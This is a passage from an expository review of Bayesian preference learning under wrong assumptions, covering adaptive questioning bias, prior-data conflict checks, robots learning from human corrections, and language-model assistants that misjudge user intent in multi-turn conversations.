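They had expected a more mistaken learner to have more bias because it would choose worse questions. That cannot be the explanation in this kind of regression. The most informative question is the one whose answer the learner predicts with the least certainty, by its own estimates, and this depends on which questions it has already asked but not on the answers. The whole list of questions is therefore fixed in advance, and within each set of experiments the learner asked the same questions however wrong its model was.

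The extra bias must come from the model's other use, predicting cases the learner has not asked about. A worse model loses more accuracy when it learns from an unrepresentative set of questions, whatever made it unrepresentative. Sloman and colleagues saw the same effect when they restricted the range of inputs in other ways. Tang and colleagues later split the prediction error into parts and found one that depends on whether the error from the chosen data adds to or offsets the model's own error.

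### Users who weigh losses more than gains

The second set of simulations is closer to asking what a user wants. The learner offers a simulated person a gamble that wins G dollars with probability p and otherwise loses L dollars, and the person either accepts it or takes nothing. The learner's aim is to predict the person's choices on all 200 possible gambles.

The learner assumes that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. In the simple version that Sloman and colleagues use, the value of a gamble is

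V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α

where α is the only unknown. It measures how quickly the value of money grows with the amount, and the learner starts with a uniform prior on it between 0 and 1. The probability that the person accepts is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−ε·V)), where ε plays the same role as the rationality parameter β and equals 1.

When the simulated people did follow this theory, adaptive questions again found the best-fitting α faster than random ones. The people in the other simulations followed cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 and which describes real choices between gambles better. It changes the formula in two ways:

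V = w(p)·G^α − w(1 − p)·Λ·L^α

Λ is a number between 1 and 2 that makes losses count for more than gains of the same size. The function w distorts probabilities, giving unlikely outcomes more weight than their odds justify. Sloman and colleagues chose the parameters so that no value of α could reproduce the person's behaviour. With these people, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones over 100 questions. A worse fit again tended to go with more bias, though less strongly than in the regressions.

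An even bet to win or lose $10 shows how a learner can miss the problem. Under the learner's formula, the gain and the loss cancel for every value of α, so it predicts that the person will accept half the time. The answer would therefore give it no information about α, and the question scores zero. But a person with a loss weight of 1.5 and both other parameters at 0.5 would accept only about a third of the time. Like the hotel assistant whose list omits quiet, the learner gives no value to a question that could show its formula is wrong. Choosing questions at random would include such bets as often as any others.

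### Assuming that answers are noisier

Sloman and colleagues found that the bias shrank when the learner assumed more randomness in the answers than there was. In the regressions, the true random variation had a standard deviation of 100. When the learner assumed 1,000, adaptive questions led to almost the same error as random ones.

Assuming more noise could reduce the bias in two ways. The learner chooses slightly different questions, which might be safer. It also makes more cautious predictions, which overlap more with the truth even when they are centred in the wrong place. To separate the two effects, the researchers reran the experiments with a learner that assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 but asked the questions chosen under the assumption of 100. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the benefit came from the more cautious predictions.

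Their error measure helps explain why caution mattered so much. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a prediction is off by 500 and the learner assumes a standard deviation of 100, the miss adds 12.5 nats to the penalty. If the learner assumes 1,000, the miss adds 0.125 nats and the wider spread adds about 2.3. The centre of the prediction is the same in both cases. A learner that assumes more noise is therefore less confident in a wrong conclusion, but it may still hold that conclusion and act on it.

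In the choices between gambles, the researchers lowered the assumed ε from 1 to 0.1, which also reduced the bias. With the lower ε, the learner's model predicts that a person who values a gamble at 2 will accept it 55% of the time, when the true figure is 88%. In a third simulation, the learner assumed a straight-line logistic regression when the truth was quadratic. Assuming more noise reduced the bias but did not remove it at any of the three noise levels they tried.

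The drawback is that the learner gets less information from each answer. If the hotel assistant treats answers as 60% reliable when they are really 80% reliable, each one changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4. A user who wants quiet would then have to answer the quiet question about 19 times, on average, to bring the odds to even, compared with 5.5 times under the right response model. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and warn that researchers whose model was nearly right could lose most of the benefit of adaptive questions.

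Assuming noisier answers also doesn't help when the prior is wrong. If the hotel assistant treats answers as 60% reliable, it still starts with the price question and takes longer to move on from it. If every answer is accurate, it asks about price twelve times in a row before asking about quiet, and by then it gives location a probability of 84%. Quiet becomes the most probable option after 18 questions, up from six. The adjustment suits a learner whose hypotheses or response model are wrong, but it harms one whose only error is giving the truth too little probability.

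### When adaptive questions only lose their advantage

Other simulations have found milder effects. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied learners that ask people to choose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. The learner assumes that a person scores each patient by adding up weighted features, but the simulated people sometimes used if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or considered facts that the learner could not see.

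The more these people departed from the learner's assumption, the smaller the advantage of adaptive questions became. When the mismatch was large, the learner predicted new choices about equally well after 30 comparisons whether its questions were adaptive or random. Adaptive questions sometimes did worse than random ones for people who used if-then rules, but only when there were few features. Adaptive questions kept their advantage when only a few pairs of features interacted.

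These results may differ from the gambling results partly because of the measure used. Keswani and colleagues measured how often the learner predicted the right choice, so a confident mistake counted no more than a hesitant one. Their learners also asked fewer questions, which leaves less time for random questions to overtake informative ones.

They also simulated people whose preferences changed partway through, as can happen when someone meets an unfamiliar moral problem. The early answers then mislead the learner both by remaining in its data and by steering its later questions. With five features, a Bayesian learner usually recovered within about 20 comparisons of the change. When there were ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 comparisons, adaptive questions often did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session.

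Merker and colleagues found that correcting the misleading prior in the coffee-carrying robot's learning method helped most after only four questions. At that point, in a simulated kitchen task where the demonstrations had neglected two features, the corrected prior did 30.8% better.

Merker and colleagues told the simulated user to judge each pair of movements only by the neglected features, while the robot kept its original prior. In all four settings, the robot's performance levelled off at a lower level than without this instruction. The user's answers no longer contained information about the irrelevant objects, so the robot never directly corrected the false preferences about them that it had learned from the demonstrations.

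## Detecting a wrong assumption and repairing the prior

The clearest sign of a wrong assumption is an answer to which the learner assigned zero probability. If a real traveller contradicted all 624 profiles of the Bayesian flight-booking assistant, the assistant would have no basis for a recommendation, but the contradiction would show that at least one of its assumptions was false. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) proves more generally that data have zero probability under the learner's predictions if every hypothesis that could have produced them has zero prior probability.

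Most learners never get proof that an assumption is wrong, because their response models allow for mistakes. If any answer can be a mistake, no series of answers is impossible, so the learner has to measure how unlikely the answers are under its assumptions.

### How surprising the answers are

Before a conversation starts, the prior and the response model together assign a probability to every series of answers the user might give. Statisticians call this the *prior predictive distribution*. In 1980 George Box proposed comparing it with the observed data. The usual measure is a P-value, which here is the total probability the learner assigned to data no more probable than those observed.

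Suppose the hotel assistant asks six times, in different words, whether quiet matters most. The table shows what the assistant infers from the number of times the user says yes.

| Yeses out of six | Probability the assistant gave this result | P-value | Probability of quiet afterwards | The same, from equal starting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2% | 0.108 | 1% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.026 | 14% | 89% |
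| 5 | 0.5% | 0.008 | 72% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Four or more yeses out of six put the P-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. A user who wants quiet gives that many 90% of the time, so six answers to the right question usually reveal the conflict. Answers about price would reveal it less clearly because they also fit a user who wants a good location.

A low P-value does not prove that the prior is wrong. Under the prior, one user in a hundred wants quiet, and this user may be one of them. Even if the prior were correct, the check would flag 2.6% of users, and only about a third of those would want quiet.

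Pooling many users gives a better test of the prior itself. If the assistant asks 1,000 users one question each about quiet, it expects 206 yeses. If 11% of them want quiet, rather than the 1% the prior assumes, about 266 will say yes, which is 4.7 standard deviations too many. With 100 users, the same error produces an excess of only 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

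Evans and Moshonov give a similar example with a continuous range of hypotheses. Their prior is centered on a success rate of about 20% and puts little probability on rates above 50%. Ten trials at a true rate of 90% produced nine successes and a P-value of 0.000117. Ten trials at a true rate of 25% produced one success and a P-value of 0.74.

### Separating the prior from the response model

The 266 yeses could also have occurred if only 1% of users want quiet, as assumed, but the others say yes by mistake 26% of the time instead of 20%. One answer from each user is not enough to distinguish a wrong prior from a wrong response model, but a second answer is if mistakes are independent. About 106 users in 1,000 would say yes twice if the prior is wrong, and about 74 would if the response model is wrong.

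Box compared all the data with the prior predictive distribution, which tests the prior and the response model together. Evans and Moshonov split the data into a summary and the remaining details. The summary, called a minimal sufficient statistic, keeps everything in the data that bears on the intent. For repeated questions about quiet, it is the number of yeses. They prove that once the summary is fixed, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the prior, so those details can test the response model but not the prior.

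The order of the answers is one detail that can test the response model whatever the prior. Suppose a user answers ten questions about quiet with five noes followed by five yeses. If the answers are independent, all 252 possible orders are equally likely. A clean switch like this suggests that the user changed their mind, or only realised during the conversation that noise mattered. Evans and Moshonov advise checking the response model first, because a conflict with the prior means little if the response model is wrong.

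An intent that nobody modelled will usually look like a failure of the response model. For the user who cares about noise, for example, no division of probability between low price and good location makes 30 cheap choices out of 50 likely.

A *posterior predictive check* also compares the answers with the learner's predictions, but uses the predictions it would make after updating on those answers. This is a poor way to find a wrong prior that the answers have already overcome. Before the six questions about quiet, the hotel assistant gave five or more yeses a probability of 0.8%. After five yeses, it would give that result a probability of 47% in a new set of six, so the check would not reveal that the prior was wrong.

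A posterior predictive check works better for the missing intent. After the 50 room choices, the assistant is nearly certain about price, and under that belief the probability of 30 or fewer cheap choices is about 0.0009.

These checks use the same answers twice, to form the belief and to test it, so they tend to understate the surprise. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) adds that if analysts choose the measure of surprise casually, the results are hard to compare between problems. Its method measures how far the data move the posterior from the prior and compares this with the movement expected under the prior, so analysts don't have to choose a summary of the data. In the hotel example, five yeses give the same P-value as before, 0.008, because only five or six yeses move the assistant's belief at least that far.

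Some learners have no formula for the probability of an answer, for example because their model of the user is a simulator. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking* (2022) describes checks for this case that need only simulated data. The learner repeatedly draws an intent from its prior and simulates a conversation, then counts how often the simulated conversation is as unusual as the real one.

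### Comparing the prior with a rival

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) places the prior inside a wider family of priors, because a P-value does not indicate which other prior would do better. If the data clearly favour another member of the family, the original prior conflicts with the data.

The simplest alternative prior for the hotel assistant gives the three intents equal probabilities. Under that prior, five yeses out of six have a probability of 13.2%, compared with 0.55% under the original, so the observed answers are 24 times as likely. This comparison is more useful than the P-value because it identifies a replacement prior as well as a problem with the original.

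Lecture slides from CBMS-MUM (2012) present comparing believable models as the proper Bayesian method, and checking a single model as a way to find out whether alternatives are needed. This approach suits an interactive assistant, which can run a check that takes little computation in every conversation and build alternative models only when the check fails. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* reports that Box also recommended alternating between drawing conclusions from a model and criticising it.

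### Whether a conflict needs repair

Some conflicts make no practical difference. To check, Evans and Moshonov suggest repeating the analysis with an uninformative prior and seeing whether the conclusions differ enough to matter. In the hotel example, quiet is the most probable intent after five yeses under both priors, so the assistant would book the same room. After four yeses, the original prior still favours price, while equal starting probabilities give quiet 89%. The conflict after four yeses therefore has more serious consequences, even though its P-value is higher.

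In their example of nine successes in ten trials, the most probable success rate is 39% under the original prior and 90% under a uniform one. More data would bring the two estimates together, but their formula guarantees a difference of at most five percentage points only after 437 trials. They find this remedy the easiest to justify scientifically, but it is the least practical one for an assistant that gets six answers.

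*On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) repeats a warning that spreading out a prior just to remove a conflict with the data introduces bias. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) describes a more moderate repair for priors over the proportions of several categories, such as the shares of guests who want each kind of room. One parameter determines how tightly the prior holds to the expected proportions. If the data conflict with the prior, the analyst lowers that parameter enough to avoid the conflict and keeps the expected proportions.

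A uniform prior over those proportions can never fail the test, so passing it is no evidence that a prior is useful. A service that ignored what it knew about past guests would avoid this kind of conflict, but it would have to ask more questions of the many users whom that knowledge described correctly.

### Learning less from a correction that makes no sense

The problem of a missing intent arises when people correct robots by hand. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body while it carries a cup. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for the cup's distance from the table. The push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry cups low.

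*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains a person's push, and learn less when none does. Most robots keep the response model's rationality parameter, β, fixed, but here the robot estimates it from each correction. A high β means the push was a sensible way to achieve something the robot knows about, and a low β means it looks almost random. The paper calls this estimate *situational confidence*.

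For a physical correction, the method has five steps:

1. The robot measures the push and calculates how it would change the planned movement.
2. It calculates the features of the changed movement, such as the cup's total distance from the table.
3. It finds the smallest push that would have produced the same features.
4. It estimates β by comparing the two pushes.
5. It converts that estimate into a probability that one of its known features explains the correction, and scales its learning accordingly.

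The estimate in the fourth step is

β̂ = k ÷ [2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have done the job, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose λ is 1 and the arm has seven joints, so k is 7. If the push has a squared size of 10 and the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5. If a push with a squared size of 2 would have been enough, β̂ is only 0.44. Someone who wants the cup lower would push straight down, so a mostly sideways push that lowers it slightly probably had another purpose.

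The robot then changes its feature weights:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (features after the push − features as planned)

Here α is the learning rate and w is the probability that a feature in the robot's model explains the correction. At w = 1, this is the ordinary learning rule, and at w = 0 the robot learns nothing. To turn β̂ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. They could then see which values of β̂ were typical when the robot's model included the relevant feature and when it did not.

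Another 12 people, all new to this robot, took part in the main user study. The robot carried a cup too high above the table in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In just one task of each pair, the robot's model included the feature that participants were correcting. Each participant saw the wrong movement and the desired one, practised, and then corrected the robot in two recorded rounds. They did this once with a fixed β and once with an estimated β, in random order and without knowing how the methods worked.

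When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its movement significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less during learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, though with 12 participants this does not prove that they were equally good. Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but did not find that the robot completed or understood the task better. This would be expected, since estimating β keeps the robot from learning something wrong but does not teach it what the person wants.

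When the robot's confidence is low, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask for clarification if it shares a task with the person, and ignore the correction if it is doing an assigned task and the person intervenes only occasionally. Robust updating rules also give answers less weight, but they do so as a precaution, without first checking for a bad fit.

### When a wrong hypothesis still fits

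The 2020 paper extends the method to full demonstrations, where the robot has time to calculate a joint probability for each combination of weights and β. The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It raises a flag if the most probable β falls below a threshold for every set of weights.

Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. When they tried to avoid a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights and high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every set of weights.

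The test failed for some demonstrations when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now avoided the laptop too, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason. Its confidence was correctly low for participants whose paths did not avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider the method's most important limitation to be that a wrong hypothesis can explain the data well enough for the mismatch to look like ordinary noise. A richer set of hypotheses makes this more likely, because almost any behavior may fit one of them. The remedy is to collect more data from more varied situations, until no single wrong hypothesis fits all of it.

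The method also cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong response model. When participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature rewarded lowering it at once. Individual demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts to follow the feature, even though the robot had the right one. All 12 demonstrations together were enough for the robot to identify it.

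The hotel example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the assistant estimates the user's reliability instead of assuming it is 80%. The best fit to 30 cheap choices out of 50 is then a reliability of 60% if the user wants a low price, or random choice if the user wants a good location. The choices are only 2.7 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, compared with more than a million times when reliability is fixed at 80%. The assistant is no longer badly overconfident, but it still cannot distinguish a careless user who wants a low price from a careful one who wants quiet.

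### Finding what a demonstration failed to teach

Situational confidence is a single judgement about a whole correction or demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead look for the particular features a person failed to teach. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup, keeping it upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

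They give each feature its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of a movement depends on

exp(Σᵢ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the term disappears whatever the value of θᵢ. If θᵢ is zero, it disappears whatever the value of βᵢ. Inattention and indifference therefore produce the same behaviour, and no analysis of the demonstrations alone can separate them.

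The demonstrations can still show which features the robot should ask about. A feature that the person controlled carefully should vary little across demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers simulate people who attend to each possible combination of features and record how much every feature varies. The robot compares the variation in ten real demonstrations with the simulated variation and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

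Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so the language model GPT-5.2 first removes features it classifies as irrelevant to the task. The prompt describes what a "typical human" would consider necessary and includes an instruction to reject doubtful cases. This filter could recreate the original problem, because it would remove the feature that a user with an unusual concern cares about.

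The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the researchers compared this request with an unexplained request for more demonstrations and with one that followed a display of the robot's current behaviour. Only the request that named the features improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The others lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016, respectively.

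Much of this difference came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed people had concentrated on the named feature, and it weighted their demonstrations accordingly. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations still changed what people attended to. Participants who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, so watching the robot's behaviour may not be enough for a user to diagnose the error.

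### Keeping, flattening and shrinking the prior

*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers, builds on this work by having the robot repair its prior before it asks pairwise questions. The robot first approximates the posterior from the demonstrations with a multidimensional bell curve over the feature weights, defined by a mean and a precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so high precision means a firm belief. The robot then edits the curve separately for each group of features.

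| Features | Example | New mean | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance from the laptop | Unchanged | Unchanged within the group |
| Underspecified | Distance from the person | Zero | Zero, so the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Zero | c × τ |

For irrelevant features, τ is the median precision of the well-taught features, and c is the share of ten language-model votes that were for "irrelevant". A unanimous vote therefore holds the weight near zero about as firmly as the demonstrations hold a typical well-taught weight. The robot also removes correlations between the three groups. The flat part is a usable prior because the robot considers only weight vectors of length at most one.

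After this repair, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so a learner that maximizes expected information gain will select questions about them without any change to the scoring rule. Because the learner uses the same belief to choose questions and interpret answers, an accurate diagnosis corrects both.

In simulations of 20 cases, with one or two underspecified features in two household scenes, the repaired prior outperformed the original by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 30.8% at most. The robot with the repaired prior also learned faster than one that kept the original prior but chose questions to learn about the flagged features. Choosing good questions was not enough because the robot still combined the answers with a misleading prior. When the researchers left the bell-curve approximation unedited, it did worse than the original posterior,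 so the benefit came from the edits.

In the user study, 12 people each answered ten questions in two tasks under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot used the original or the repaired prior, and whether it explained which feature it was unsure about. After ten questions, the repaired prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and together they improved it by more than the sum of the two. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. The robot was given the correct sorting of features, so the study tested the repair but not the diagnosis.

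The researchers also ran the learned movements on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the robot with the original prior still carried the knife closer to it after ten simulated answers. With the repaired prior, the robot kept clear of both the cat and the stove.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards good information. In the coffee scene, this happened when the feature the demonstrations had actually neglected was height above the table. The edit reset the wrongly flagged feature's weight to zero, and the robot was already doing worse than one with the correct sorting before it asked its first question. It then had to use questions to relearn what it had already known. Merker and colleagues leave revising the sorting as answers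 arrive to future work, so for now a sorting mistake lasts for the whole session.

Flattening a prior is therefore worthwhile only if the diagnosis is accurate enough. The hotel assistant could also flatten its prior by mistake, after a few slips from a user who wants the cheapest room. It would then lose its correct assumption about that user and need more answers to recover it from equal starting probabilities.

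Explanations can also go wrong, because the user is told to ignore every feature except the one named. In simulations with one underspecified feature, the robot with both the repaired prior and an explanation improved quickly and then got worse. Each answer strengthened its belief about the named feature, and because the length of the weight vector is limited, the other weights had to shrink. The answers contained no information about how to balance the features, so nothing stopped the shrinking. The decline did not appear with two underspecified features.

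Some participants noticed the difficulty. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features personally. Explanations still helped in the user study after ten questions, although each task had only one underspecified feature. Real people may not ignore the other features as completely as the simulated user did. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they have not tested when or how fast to do this.

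### Adding an intent or a feature

All of these repairs redistribute probability among features the robot already has. If none of them fits, the robot needs a new one. Bobu and colleagues wanted their robot to identify missing features and add them to its model, but noted that a single correction is very little data for choosing among all the features that might be missing. Two years later, they still listed switching to a richer hypothesis space as future work.

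According to Merker and colleagues, designers can write new features by hand, a robot can learn them from data, or a language model can generate them from a description of the task. Their own experiments start with a fixed list and use the language model only to shorten it. Users can also supply missing features, as in GATE, where open-ended interviews let them raise concerns that nobody had listed, whereas a choice between two movements reveals a missing concern only indirectly.

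A learner can also reserve some probability for users who fit none of its specific hypotheses. Suppose the hotel assistant gives price and location 49.5% each, and 1% to a catch-all user who picks cheap rooms at some unknown rate, with every rate equally likely. After 30 cheap choices out of 50, the catch-all has a probability of 39%. This is high enough to justify asking an open question, but it does not show what the user wants. Four cheap choices out of six would raise the catch-all's probability only from 1% to 1.1%, because they also fit a user who wants a low price.

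If the user then mentions noise, the assistant can add quiet to its list and go back over the stored choices. Suppose it gives quiet the catch-all's 1% and works out from the rooms' noise levels that a user who wants quiet would pick the cheap room 60% of the time. The 50 old choices then raise the probability of quiet to 79%. An assistant that had kept only its latest posterior could not do this, because it would have no choices to reinterpret. In a longer conversation, the assistant may also have to find the turn it first misread.

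An assistant cannot always repair its prior using old answers. If it has only asked whether price matters most, it cannot tell a user who cares most about quiet from one who cares most about location, so it would need to ask a new question.

The assistant may also invent an intent to fit a few odd choices. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps rebuilding its hypothesis space may overfit the most recent observations. If the assistant had chosen 60% because it matched the 50 choices, the good fit would not be evidence that the user wants quiet. A fairer test is to predict the user's next few choices before seeing them and check whether those predictions are more accurate than the old list's.

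## Wrong first assumptions in language-model assistants

A user asks a chatbot for a hotel in Lisbon on Friday, and it replies with the three cheapest rooms. The chatbot acted as if it had a prior with 90% on price, though nobody gave it one. A language model writes each reply according to how probable the possible continuations are, given the text so far. When a request leaves something out, the model fills the gap according to the same probabilities, which therefore work as an implicit prior about the user.

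### Where an unwritten prior comes from

A language-model assistant's first assumptions about what a user wants come mostly from training. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that because models learn from the writing of millions of people, they tend to treat an ambiguous request as if it came from an average user. The researchers add that later training, which rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones, encourages models to guess rather than ask.

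The prompt then shifts these assumptions. The assistant should think the user is more likely to want a central location if the developer says the service is for business travellers, and more likely to want somewhere quiet if the user mentions a newborn baby.

Earlier turns, including the model's own replies, also shift its assumptions about what the user wants. The effect of its own replies is where a language model differs most from the Bayesian loop. When the hotel assistant proposes a cheap room, only the user's reaction is evidence about the user. But a language model conditions on the whole transcript, so its own guess about price becomes part of the text from which it predicts what the user wants.

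An implicit prior is hard to inspect. A developer could send a model the same vague request for a hotel room a hundred times and count how often it makes each assumption, but this would measure the model's choices rather than the probabilities behind them. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the user caring most about price, and always acts on the most likely assumption, it would offer a cheap room all hundred times.

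### Writing the prior down

GATE's interviewer starts from an implicit prior of this kind. OPEN, which Kunal Handa and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), makes the prior explicit. A language model lists the features that might matter for a task and ranks them, and the ranking sets the starting weights. A Bayesian procedure then picks the most informative questions and updates on the answers, while the language model phrases each question in everyday words. In user studies, OPEN did better than earlier methods that used only a language model or only Bayesian question selection.

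The ranking still comes from the model's training, so it can describe the average user. But a developer can read and correct it, for example by adding a feature that the language model failed to list.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) take the prior from other users instead. Their example is two people who ask an assistant about a headache. One is pregnant and must avoid ibuprofen, while the other has a race tomorrow and wants ibuprofen. A request like this involves 20 to 30 possible preferences, such as safety, speed, tone and level of detail, which is too many to cover in five questions, and each user cares about only two to four of them.

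Their system, Pep (Preference Elicitation with Priors), first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It represents each person by a hidden variable z, and assumes that the person's preferences are independent once z is known:

P(profile | z, task) = P(v₁ | z, task) × P(v₂ | z, task) × …

Here v₁ is the person's preference on the first criterion, and so on. For a new user, Pep keeps a posterior over z and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer. It picks either the question that should reveal the most about z or the one whose answer is most uncertain. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including the criteria it never asked about, and passes the prediction to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

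The researchers tested Pep on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 100 problems of each type and 50 simulated users per problem. On their scale, a reply written without any information about the user scores 0, and one written with the user's true profile scores 100.

| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing its own questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
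| The same model after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Assume the average user, ask nothing | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Most of Pep's score comes from data about the population of users. Treating every user as average and asking nothing scores 75.5 on average, and Pep's five questions add about five points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, asked questions and still scored far below 75.5, but it had no data about other users. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the final reply often led the model to follow a fixed script. On the mathematical problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

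Pep's gain over the average comes mainly from the correlations. When Bose and colleagues removed them, the score stayed close to the average user's, no matter how many questions the system asked. With the correlations, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap to the true profile, and five random ones closed 21%.

### Users unlike the population

Bose and colleagues point out that a reply tuned to the average user will fail people who are far from average, but they don't break down their results by how unusual users are. An average gain of five points could include losses for some users.

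Pep would probably serve users worst when their preferences don't follow the usual correlations. With five questions and at least 20 criteria, it has to infer 15 or more preferences from the user's answers about the others. Suppose that half of all users want reassurance rather than clinical detail, but that nine in ten of those who worry about a medicine's safety do. Once a user mentions safety, the system gives reassurance a probability of 90%, and its uncertainty about that preference falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so asking about it seems less useful. The one in ten of these users who wants clinical detail may then get reassurance without having had a chance to object, because a truthful answer about safety made the system more wrong about the other preference. An assistant could ask more and infer less, but that would be worse for users whom the correlations describe correctly.

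Bose and colleagues dropped every criterion that three or fewer users cared about before the test, because so few cases give no reliable statistics. A deployed system built the same way would leave those concerns out of its hypothesis space. The researchers also warn that correlations learned from a population can carry its social biases.

### Guessing early and sticking to the guess

An assistant with a wrong implicit prior could still do well if it revised its first guess as the user said more. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One instruction is a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who needs 60. In the conversational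 version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one per turn.

Across six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Dividing the information caused little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score. The conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so on most tasks the model had several attempts.

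Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The score in a model's better runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on the same instruction. The gap was still around 30 points with the model's randomness set to zero, possibly because a small difference in the first reply determines which assumptions the rest of the conversation builds on.

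The researchers trace the losses to several behaviors. Models offer a complete solution before they have the details, then rely too much on that solution when the details arrive. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and write long replies that introduce assumptions. The two models trained to reason at length, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were 33% longer. The exception was translation, where each turn added two sentences to translate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost almost nothing on this task, probably because new sentences did not change the translation of the old ones.

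Reminding the model of earlier details helped only partly. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when the details were spread over a conversation. Repeating all earlier details in every message raised the conversation score to 65.3, and repeating them once at the end raised it to 76.6. Even when the last message restated every fact, the earlier replies still in the transcript seem to have made the answer worse.

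The users in this experiment were simulated, which could bias the result in either direction. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, since real users may never supply all the details. But the simulated user mostly supplies the next detail, while many real users would object to a wrong answer, which is useful evidence.

### An average user, or the model's own words?

Liu and colleagues explain the same losses differently. They split the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, into a sum over the possible intents I:

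P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

One account distinguishes between a model's ability to do a task once the intent is clear and its inference about that intent. On this account, the model has the ability but infers the intent wrongly, because people write in fragments and the model assumes they want what the average user wants. If so, a larger model would only learn more accurately what the average user wants.

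Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the transcript and rewrites it as one complete request before the assistant answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model writes by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. They used five examples per task and tested the method on code, database queries, software commands and school mathematics.

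| Model | One full message | In pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

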